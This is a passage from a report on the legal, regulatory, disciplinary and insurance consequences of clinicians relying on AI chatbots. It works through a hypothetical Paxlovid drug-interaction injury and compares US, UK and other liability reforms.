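FSMB is revisiting the subject with a new workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*). The group will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, but will also consider decision support, documentation, consent and disclosure. Its report is scheduled to reach the federation's delegates in April 2027, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a conference presentation by an FSMB speaker giving personal views.

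Boards have moved slowly on AI so far. Sherman cites a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, 24 of which had put AI on the agenda since 2023. Most had reached only what Sherman calls "awareness".

Some outside groups want faster action. On 30 July 2026, 11 organisations wrote to FSMB's president. They included Physicians for a National Health Program and the American Federation of Teachers, which also represents healthcare workers. The letter, published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), mainly concerns AI that renews prescriptions. Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend a pilot of such a system, but the state declined. The signatories want boards to oppose these systems until someone has reviewed their legality and safety.

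Two of the letter's five principles would also affect a doctor who consults a chatbot. One is that a physician's oversight must be "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when clinicians override or reject AI. The other is that any AI-assisted clinical interaction should leave a record of the information used, the recommendation and the clinician's response. Boards need such records to investigate, but a private chatbot account may not supply them.

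### New Mexico's policy

The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024), revised in August 2025, shows how a state can turn general advice into firmer rules. It covers doctors and physician assistants who use AI in any clinical capacity. AI "must not replace" their clinical reasoning, and their AI tools must comply with privacy law. They must tell patients when AI is used in their care, what it does, what its limits are and that the practitioner makes the final decision. The board is less strict about knowledge of AI, stating only that licensees "should" have a basic understanding of it and encouraging training.

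A tool must meet at least one of three criteria: it has authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, it is decision support that aids a licensed practitioner, or it clearly discloses its intended use, limitations, training data sources and known biases. A doctor who used a consumer chatbot would probably have to argue that it was decision support, despite the maker's disclaimer. The policy also seems to allow tools without federal clearance if their use meets the ordinary standard of care, so the board could read the criteria generously.

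The New Mexico Medical Board says it may respond to violations with letters of concern, reprimands, fines, mandatory retraining, or suspension or revocation of the licence. It relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which requires reasonable skill and safety, and it warns that failing to understand or oversee AI could be unprofessional conduct. A doctor's lawyer would argue that the board must prove a breach of the Act and cannot punish a departure from the board's policy alone. Because the board decides case by case, a clinician would probably not lose a licence over an unreported chatbot question that had no consequences.

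### State laws on clinicians' use of AI

Statutes bind clinicians more directly than board guidance does. Their requirements differ, and so do the agencies that enforce them.

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | A practitioner using AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, must stay within the scope of their licence, review records the AI creates and tell the patient | Attorney general, through civil penalties; licensing agencies after repeated violations |
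| Texas HB 149 (in force 2026) | A provider must disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment, normally by the day of treatment | Attorney general, who can recommend further sanctions by a licensing agency |
| California AB 3030 (in force 2025) | Messages about a patient's clinical information written by generative AI must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them | Medical boards for doctors; the state health department for facilities |
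| California AB 489 (in force 2026) | AI must not imply that it is a licensed health professional | The relevant licensing board |
| Illinois therapy law (2025) | Therapists must not let AI make therapeutic decisions or treat clients, and must review treatment plans it drafts | State professional regulator, through fines |

SB 1188 is the most relevant of these to the Paxlovid prescription. It counts treatment recommendations based on a patient's record as a diagnostic purpose. The doctor would argue that checking an interaction is not diagnosis, but that argument is weaker if the doctor pasted in the patient's drug list and asked what to prescribe. HB 149 is broader in that it covers treatment generally, but it requires disclosure that the patient is interacting with AI, and it is unclear whether that includes a chatbot only the doctor used. Telling the patient about the chatbot would be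 the safest course under both laws.

In California, AB 3030 would not apply, because the doctor did not send the patient anything the chatbot had written. If the doctor had sent an AI-drafted message about the new prescription, it would not have needed a disclaimer as long as the doctor had read and reviewed it. The exemption could therefore reward cursory review, which has missed errors in experiments, although a doctor who only skimmed the message might struggle to show that they had reviewed it.

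The Medical Board of California (2026) reported in its mid-year newsletter that it was following more bills. AB 1979 would restrict the use of AI in making clinical decisions. AB 2575 would require notices to people who use clinical decision support, and aims to protect staff from retaliation for overriding or relying on that support. SB 903 would limit AI in psychotherapy and require consent before AI records a session. Lawyers need to check which of these bills became law and when they take effect.

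### Complaints to the British regulators

British regulators have begun to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. The Health Service Journal first reported this on 6 July 2026 in *First complaints made over clinician use of AI*, and Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarised the report's figures.

| Regulator | 2025 | 2026, to the time of the report | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | 8 complaints about 8 doctors | 6 complaints about 5 doctors, in the first half of the year | Of the 2025 complaints, 6 closed at triage, 1 closed after investigation and 1 still under investigation |
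| Nursing and Midwifery Council | 4 referrals | 1 referral | 1 of the 5 went to a full investigation |

The General Medical Council received 13,645 concerns about doctors in 2025, according to Dean's *Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year* (2026), so the eight about AI made up about one in 1,700. Two of those eight went to investigation, compared with the 10 per cent of all complaints that pass triage according to the RCGP (2026), the professional body for GPs. If each complaint had a one in ten chance of going further, two or more out of eight would do so about 19 per cent of the time, so the difference does not show that the regulator treats AI more severely.

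The figures also do not separate chatbots from other AI, such as software that transcribes consultations. The "sharp increase" in AI-generated complaints reported by the pharmacy regulator is a separate measure. It counts complaints that people wrote with AI, whatever the pharmacist was accused of (Bone, 2026, *‘Sharp increase’ in AI-generated complaints as fitness to practise concerns rise*).

Patient Safety Learning notes that much remains unclear about who is responsible for what. A national commission set up by the government has since published its recommendations, and Fitness to Practise News ran the headline *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026).

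### Published disciplinary decisions

None of the disciplinary decisions described here was based on a clinician's use of a chatbot to treat a patient. In the closest case, a British tribunal in March 2026 struck off a dietitian who had used AI to answer questions in a job interview two years earlier. The allegation in HCPTS's *Aiwanehi Sandra Aigbokhaevbo* (2026) was that she had dishonestly used AI "or other assistive technology". Alton Herald's *Surrey healthcare worker struck off for using AI to cheat* reports that she denied it, showed no remorse and, in the panel's view, told further lies. She lost her registration because of dishonesty, not because the software gave a wrong answer.

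Another British case, which did not involve AI, shows the danger of using a personal phone for patient information. *Surgeon who sent wound photos on WhatsApp handed further suspension* (Pye, 2026) describes a surgeon who sent two photographs of a leg wound with a screen in the background that could identify the patient. Police found the photographs while searching the phone over an unrelated matter. A tribunal suspended the surgeon for six months, and a later hearing added a year because the surgeon had not engaged with the regulator.

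Employers may act well before a board does. In Australia, a trainee GP put a referral letter into ChatGPT to "finesse" the wording without checking the practice's AI policy. AusDoc's *GP registrar who uploaded referral letter to ChatGPT nearly loses their job* reports that this almost ended the trainee's employment shortly before their final exams. A referral letter may contain everything needed to identify a patient, even if the clinician only wants help with its wording.

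### The Paxlovid doctor before a board

A board would probably accept that the doctor's care was poor. The doctor fell short of FSMB's guidance by applying no independent judgment to the answer and having no good reason for following it, and may also have recorded nothing. In New Mexico, failing to tell the patient about the chatbot would be a separate breach of the policy. In California, however, the board would have to prove gross negligence, repeated negligence or another ground. Prescribing a well-known dangerous combination without a one-minute check could support a charge of gross negligence, but an expert might reasonably call it a single ordinary lapse.

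In the United Kingdom, a case about one such mistake by an otherwise careful doctor would often end without a tribunal, especially if the doctor had admitted the mistake and changed their practice. An investigation is more likely here because the patient was hospitalised, which shows how serious the risk was.

A board would ask more questions if the doctor used a personal account, though doing so is not misconduct in itself. If the doctor typed in identifiable information, they may face a confidentiality charge regardless of the prescription. If the hospital had banned chatbots, the board could ask why the doctor ignored the ban. The account history may also show whether the lapse was part of a pattern. Sixty drug questions followed by 60 unchecked prescriptions would show repeated carelessness, while a record of checking answers against drug labels would support the doctor's claim that this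 lapse was out of character.

With so few decisions to go on, the likely responses below are predictions from what boards usually weigh.

| What the doctor did | Main concern | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on one unchecked answer, then admitted it and retrained | Competence | No action, advice or a warning |
| Routinely prescribed on unchecked answers | Competence and risk of repetition | Supervision, retraining or other conditions |
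| Pasted identifiable records into a consumer account | Confidentiality | Anything from advice to suspension, depending on scale and intent |
| Deleted the conversation or lied about it | Honesty | Suspension or loss of the licence |

The doctor controls the last of these entirely. After the patient's collapse, the doctor should keep the chatbot conversation, tell the hospital what happened and get legal advice before answering the board. Any correction to the notes should carry its true date. A doctor in the United Kingdom should also consider filing a formal incident report. The GMC requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices, including software and digital tools that use AI. A consumer chatbot may not legally be a device, but reporting the error would warn others and help show the insight a tribunal looks for.

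## Check insurance cover and what the liability rules encourage

The Paxlovid doctor should tell their malpractice insurer about the patient's collapse before the patient's lawyer writes. Malpractice insurance pays a clinician's legal costs and any damages up to a limit, and many American policies also pay for a lawyer in a licensing case. The doctor also needs to know whether the policy covers an injury differently when a chatbot contributed to it. An NHS doctor seldom has to ask, because the state schemes cover staff even when they use tools their trust has not approved.

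### Which policies exclude AI

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it as they would for any others. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". A malpractice policy typically covers claims over the professional services a doctor gave or failed to give. Prescribing Paxlovid is a professional service even if the doctor consulted a chatbot first, so a policy that doesn't mention AI should cover a claim over the prescription.

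The Doctors Company, which Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) calls the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had "no exclusion for AI" in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, told Medical Economics that it would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim, and would "potentially indemnify" them. But her remark is more than a year old and isn't a term of the policy. A doctor who relies on a chatbot should ask their insurer whether it covers claims involving AI, and keep the written answer.

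Some other malpractice insurers have added riders (policy amendments) for practices that rely heavily on AI. Srivastava says these often limit cover to uses approved by the Food and Drug Administration and exclude experimental features. Under such a rider, the Paxlovid doctor could have no cover for a claim based on a consumer chatbot's answer. ChatGPT for Clinicians might not be covered either, because software exempt from device regulation has no approval. Cover could be disputed even for an authorised device, since the agency "clears" most AI devices and reserves "approved" for a stricter process. A doctor offered a rider like this should ask the insurer to name the tools it covers.

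Medical Economics reports that European insurers have begun to set lower limits, higher deductibles or preconditions for cover when a clinician uses an unvalidated AI tool or uses one outside its authorised purpose. These insurers seldom exclude AI outright.

The exclusions that have attracted most attention apply to a different kind of insurance, commercial general liability, which protects a business against claims by outsiders, such as a visitor who slips on a wet floor. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for these policies. Lyons reports that the form, CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system, or a model trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text. ChatGPT fits that definition.

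American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. If a malpractice insurer copied the phrase into its own policy, it could argue that the whole Paxlovid claim arose out of generative AI, even though the doctor's main mistake was not looking up two drugs.

General liability policies usually exclude injuries from treatment already, so the AI exclusion matters less to a medical practice than it may seem. It could still matter when it is unclear whether an injury came from treatment. For example, if a chatbot on a clinic's website told a visitor to ignore chest pain, the general liability insurer could refuse the claim because AI was involved, while the malpractice insurer could argue that no professional had treated the visitor.

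The exclusion could be serious for a small AI developer. A claim for bodily injury normally falls under the developer's general liability policy, where CG4047 applies. Many technology companies also carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from faulty services, but those policies often exclude bodily injury. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in errors and omissions policies too. A patient with a good claim against such a developer might find that it has neither insurance nor enough money to pay.

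| Policy | What it mainly covers | AI terms to look for | Effect on the Paxlovid claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's or hospital's malpractice policy | Injuries from treatment | A rider limiting cover to authorised tools | Covered if the policy is silent, but perhaps not under such a rider |
| Practice's general liability policy | Visitors' injuries, damage to property, defamation | CG4047 or similar wording | Little, because it usually excludes treatment already |
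| Developer's general liability policy | Injuries to outsiders | CG4047 or similar wording | Could leave the developer to pay from its own funds |

Insurers have a sound reason to worry, because a model that misses the verapamil interaction may miss it for every doctor who asks, while a careless doctor usually injures only their own patients. One insurer could then face many similar claims at once, with few past losses to guide its pricing. Lyons compares this to hacking losses about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered them by accident, then excluded them and sold separate cyber policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers as preparing to do something similar with AI. If malpractice insurers followed, a doctor might need separate cover for chatbot use.

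### Claims that arrive after the policy changes

Many American doctors buy "claims-made" insurance, which usually applies the terms in force when the patient makes the claim. Suppose the Paxlovid doctor prescribed in 2026 under a policy that did not mention AI, the insurer added an AI exclusion when the doctor renewed in 2027, and the patient sued in 2028. The doctor could have no cover for the prescription, even though the 2026 policy would have covered it.

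Many of these policies let a doctor report an incident before anyone claims, and any later claim is then covered on the terms in force when the doctor reported it. This is a good reason to tell the insurer about the collapse immediately. "Occurrence" policies avoid the problem because they apply the terms in force when the injury happened.

A renewal form may also ask whether the doctor uses AI. If the answer is false, the insurer might later refuse to pay a claim or cancel the policy, so a doctor should disclose a private chatbot account to the insurer even after hiding it from the hospital.

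The Canadian Medical Protective Association and the Medical Protection Society in Britain are mutual organisations that generally help members at their own discretion rather than under an insurance contract, so they can turn down a case without an AI exclusion. Their members should look for published statements on AI and ask about any use those statements leave unclear.

### How few claims insurers have to go on

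Srivastava said in October 2025 that most insurers were seeing only "limited AI-specific claims". She gave no number and did not define the term, which could cover claims about a faulty scan reader, a wrong note from transcription software or a chatbot's drug advice. An insurer that sees only the medical notes would also miss most use of clinicians' private chatbot accounts.

Insurers' surveys cannot replace a count of claims. Rosanes (2026), in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*, reports that the insurer Beazley found a gap between what digital health executives fear and what drives claims. The finding is about companies that offer digital health services, which face different claims from an individual doctor using a chatbot. Beazley also sells insurance to these companies.

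### What doctors ask their defence organisation

Doctors' requests for legal advice show what worries them before anyone sues. The Canadian Medical Protective Association defends about 95 per cent of Canada's practising doctors and runs a helpline. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) examines the helpline's 46 advice cases about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. One researcher coded all 46, a second independently coded half, and the two agreed 97 per cent of the time.

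The helpline recorded 12,135 advice cases in those two years, and about four in every 1,000 concerned AI. There were 22 AI cases in the last ten months of 2023, 24 in 2024 and none in the first two months of 2025. Doctors were adopting AI quickly at the time, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how many were using it.

Many of the callers wanted to use an AI scribe, which drafts the medical note from a recording of the consultation. They asked whether the patient's consent had to be in writing, whether a draft counted as part of the medical record, and whether a product that complied with American privacy law also complied with Canada's. Some asked whether the indemnity in a supplier's contract would protect them if the AI made an error or leaked data. Others had built their own tools and asked what they could be liable for. Only a few cases involved AI for diagnosis.

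The study is therefore better evidence about note-taking than about drug advice. Family doctors accounted for 40 of the 46 cases, and a doctor could appear more than once. The researchers worked from the advisers' written summaries, which probably emphasise legal risk because the advisers work for a legal helpline. A more basic limit is that doctors who look up drug interactions on a private account, and see nothing wrong with it, have no reason to call.

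The legal scholar Sara Gerke and her team asked 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union about liability in six focus groups for CLASSICA, a European research project. According to Medical Economics, the surgeons generally accepted that they would keep final responsibility even when they used AI. They did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected that to change. Some thought others should share the liability if a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.

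Most of the surgeons doubted that manufacturers would carry much liability without a clear defect. In Physicians Practice, Gerke describes them as "very skeptical about holding manufacturers liable", which could mean they thought it unlikely or unfair. Eighteen surgeons are too few to represent the profession, and their views on AI for the operating theatre may not apply to chatbots. Their views are still useful evidence on incentives, because doctors act on the law as they understand it. A surgeon who expects to be blamed regardless will not check less carefully because a developer might also be liable.

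### How clinicians respond to the risk

A doctor who fears liability can check the chatbot's answers more carefully, stop using it, or keep using it without recording it. Insurance weakens the financial reason to check, because the insurer pays the damages and American malpractice premiums depend mostly on specialty and location. The doctor still has reason to avoid injuring the patient, both from concern for the patient and from dread of a lawsuit or licensing case.

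Existing law gives doctors more reason to avoid chatbots than to adopt them. A doctor who relies on a wrong answer may face a strong claim, while the argument that a doctor should have consulted a chatbot is weak. Doctors also lose little by avoiding the tool. If a chatbot would have caught a dangerous drug combination, the patient is the one harmed and will probably never know that a chatbot could have prevented it.

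Most doctors find chatbots too useful to give up, so legal pressure may just lead them to hide their use. If a doctor didn't check a chatbot's answer, a note that they used it would count against them, so they have a motive to leave it out of the patient's record unless someone is likely to find the conversation. Records are therefore least complete in the cases where a court most needs them.

Poor records also make it harder to design a good liability rule. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a theoretical paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, models an AI that acts as the doctor. If the medical record can separate the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and the natural course of the disease, making the AI's operator pay for the AI's errors gives the operator the right incentive to be careful. If the record cannot separate them, the same payment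 can also compensate patients for harm caused by their own failures to follow instructions, and there may be no rule that gives everyone the right incentive. The model does not cover a doctor using a chatbot as a tool, but the same problem arises there. Without a record of the conversation, a court cannot tell whether the Paxlovid chatbot missed the interaction or the doctor forgot to mention verapamil, so it cannot make whoever could have prevented the injury pay for it.

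### How hospitals respond

A hospital pays for its employees' negligence whatever its chatbot policy says. Many large hospitals also insure themselves for the first part of each claim, so they bear the cost of an injury more directly than an insured doctor does. That should encourage them to supply a safe tool or build a drug-interaction check into the prescribing software.

The incentive is weaker for doctors who are independent contractors, since the hospital is usually liable only if it knew or should have known about the danger. A manager might therefore prefer not to ask staff about private accounts or look at the web logs, though published safety warnings make that risky. A ban is similarly attractive because it costs almost nothing to issue and gives the hospital someone to blame.

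A hospital that supplies a tool spends more and ends up with logs that a patient's lawyer can request. But as a paying customer, it has more influence over the developer than a doctor with a free account does.

### The $1 million fix

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to make its chatbot check every drug question against a reliable database, and that this would prevent 40 injuries costing $50,000 each. The fix would avoid $2 million of harm, so it is worth making. But if the developer bears only 20 per cent of those losses, the fix saves it $400,000 (0.20 × $2 million) and leaves it $600,000 worse off. Liability alone would justify the expense only if the developer bore more than half the losses.

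Even a developer that was liable for everything might not make the fix, because many injured patients never claim. If 16 of the 40 claimed, the fix would save the developer $800,000, which is still less than it costs. Patients who do claim may also struggle to prove their case. Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, says they may be unable to learn how a product works or to propose a reasonable alternative design, and that the defendants may blame one another.

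This does not mean the developer should always bear the whole loss. Suppose the 40 injuries come from 100,000 answers, and doctors could prevent nine-tenths of the injuries by looking up each answer at a cost of $5. The lookups would cost $500,000 and the four remaining injuries $200,000, for a total of $700,000, which is less than the $1 million fix. If the same 40 injuries came from 400,000 answers, the lookups alone would cost $2 million, and the fix would be much the better choice. A widely used chatbot is therefore a good candidate for a central fix, but making the developer pay for everything could remove the doctor's reason to make a cheap check.

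Contracts can fill some of the gap. In the original example, doctors, hospitals and patients bear the other $1.6 million, so they would gain by jointly paying the developer the missing $600,000. A large hospital group could write a similar arrangement into its purchase contract, by paying more for a database check or by requiring the developer to compensate it for missed interactions. David Simon suggests in Physicians Practice that a buyer ask the maker, "are you going to pay for my defense?" Smaller hospitals may prefer to wait for someone else to pay, since they would get the improved product anyway. A doctor with a consumer account cannot negotiate.

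Contracts can also widen the gap. A developer can limit its own liability or require the hospital to cover its losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's new liability framework targets such indemnity clauses. Disclaimers may also protect developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of the Alabama heart-screening software escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a licence clause protects a developer as well as a $1 million fix does, the developer will be tempted to add the clause instead.

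Reputational damage could make up the missing $600,000 if the developer expected dangerous answers to lose it that much business. OpenAI had already added medical source search to its clinician edition without a court order, and it advertises the resulting test scores. This pressure works best on errors that the public sees, and a missed drug interaction in one doctor's private conversation would rarely become news. A developer competing on a benchmark also has most reason to improve what the benchmark measures.

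A regulator can require a check before a product goes on sale and order a repair afterwards, without waiting for injuries or working out who should pay for them. But medical device rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot only if its maker intends a medical use, so strict rules could encourage a developer to disclaim that use and change nothing else. The parties also disagree about how much regulation to add. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that are not based on a product's actual risk.

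### Five ways to change the incentives

Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many US states had introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed one in 2026 by the time it was published. The main proposals differ in whose behaviour they would change, and most would do little to help the Paxlovid patient.

| Reform | Behaviour it is meant to change | Who would pay the Paxlovid patient |
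|---|---|---|
| Treat AI as a product | Developers make medical answers safer | The doctor's side, and the developer too if the chatbot was defective |
| Safe harbour for clinicians | Doctors make and record a set check | The doctor's side, because the doctor made no check |
| Liability on the institution | Hospitals test the tools they require | As now, because nobody required the chatbot |
| No-fault compensation | Clinicians report errors openly | A public or industry fund |
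| UK National Commission's recommendations | Developers and hospitals monitor tools in use | As now |

#### Treating AI as a product

Strict product liability would raise the developer's share of the losses without making patients prove that the developer was careless. In the example, that could make the $1 million fix worthwhile for the developer.

Making developers pay for every injury could also lead them to stop answering medical questions. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers earn its developer $1 million a year, cause $2 million of injuries and prevent $6 million of others. Patients as a whole are $4 million better off with the answers. But the developer would lose $1 million a year and do better to refuse the questions, because it would have to pay for the injuries it causes and would not collect the value of those it prevents.

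For example, a wave of lawsuits led two of the three American makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to leave the market, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose.

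The example exaggerates the risk for chatbots in one respect, because product liability makes a developer pay only for injuries caused by a defect, not for every wrong answer. A developer can also raise the price of a product it sells to hospitals, but it is more likely to remove medical answers from a free consumer chatbot, and some of the people who use those chatbots cannot easily see a doctor. A court could reduce that danger by comparing the chatbot with a feasible safer design, as many states already do, instead of with a perfect adviser.

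#### A safe harbour for clinicians

A safe harbour protects a person from liability if they follow set steps. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

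"As intended" is a loose condition, since it could protect a doctor who merely followed the developer's instructions. A tighter version might require the doctor to use a tool on the hospital's approved list, look up the answer in a named independent source, and record both results. Doctors would then have less reason to hide chatbot use, because they could claim the protection only by producing the record.

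If a doctor completed every step and the advice was still wrong, a patient with no claim against the developer might receive nothing. Doctors could also treat the steps as a form to fill in, and legislators would struggle to keep them up to date as models changed. Maine tried something similar in the 1990s, when it let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, but few used the defence. The association represents the people it wants to protect, but its demand for compulsory insurance does address part of the objection. That insurance would have to cover bodily injury from generative AI, which CG4047 excludes.

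#### Liability on the institution

The American Medical Association also wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology suppliers to be responsible when they require doctors to use a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the association's earlier issue brief, which gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. It makes sense for a hospital to pay for harm caused by a tool it imposes, because it can test the tool on hundreds of cases before buying it and track errors across all its staff, whereas a doctor sees one patient at a time. Sometimes the doctor cannot tell that the AI relied on an out-of-date diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results.

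A hospital could avoid this liability by calling the tool optional while giving doctors so many patients that they couldn't finish the day without it. To prevent this, legislators would have to define "required" by how the work is organised in practice, which would be hard to prove in court. The liability could also deter a cautious hospital from adopting a tool that would prevent more injuries than it causes, particularly if the hospital is too small to test it.

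#### No-fault compensation

New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was careless. In return, patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. If the Paxlovid case had happened there, the patient would have had to show that the treatment caused the collapse and that the collapse was not an ordinary consequence of it, but not that the doctor, the hospital or the developer was at fault.

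A clinician who does not fear a lawsuit has less reason to hide a chatbot conversation, so other hospitals could learn about a dangerous answer sooner. The patient also avoids the cost of proving how the software worked. But a fund that pays for everything gives nobody a financial reason to prevent the next injury. New Zealand relies partly on professional discipline to prevent injuries, and its licensing bodies have no power over a foreign AI company. A fund could instead charge each developer according to the injuries its product causes, but it would then need the same evidence about causes that a court needs and would lose some of its savings.

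A fund only for AI injuries would also treat patients unequally. Someone injured after a doctor misread a chatbot's answer could receive automatic compensation, while someone with the same injury after a doctor misread a textbook would have to prove negligence.

#### The UK National Commission's recommendations

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers display. The regulator would first authorise a new AI model for use under close supervision, then permit wider use once it had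 performed safely with real patients. Devices would be monitored for as long as they were in use, and the public could search for safety problems with a particular product.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to specify who will control which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after a tool goes into use. Manufacturers that break the rules could face fines. The commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device and closer scrutiny of some AI products that manufacturers now register in the lowest risk class without an outside assessment.

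These measures could bring about the $1 million fix even if patients never sued. Monitoring would reveal the missed interactions, and a fine or a restricted authorisation could cost the developer more than its 20 per cent share of the damages. A hospital's contract could also require the repair. Staged authorisation partly addresses the worry about losing useful tools, because it lets a promising model reach some patients while its makers collect evidence.

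The recommendations do not settle who pays an injured patient. Members of the National AI Commission considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare, according to the minutes of its second meeting. The Commission recommends that the health department bring organisations together to ensure that patients have redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. This would not amount to a compensation scheme, and "below a reasonable standard" is close to the negligence test that patients must already meet.

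The proposals would also miss much of the chatbot use that hospitals cannot see. A contract between a developer and an NHS trust has no effect on a doctor's personal chatbot account, and staged authorisation would apply to a consumer chatbot only if the new definition of a device included it. The government has promised a formal response but has not said which recommendations it will adopt.
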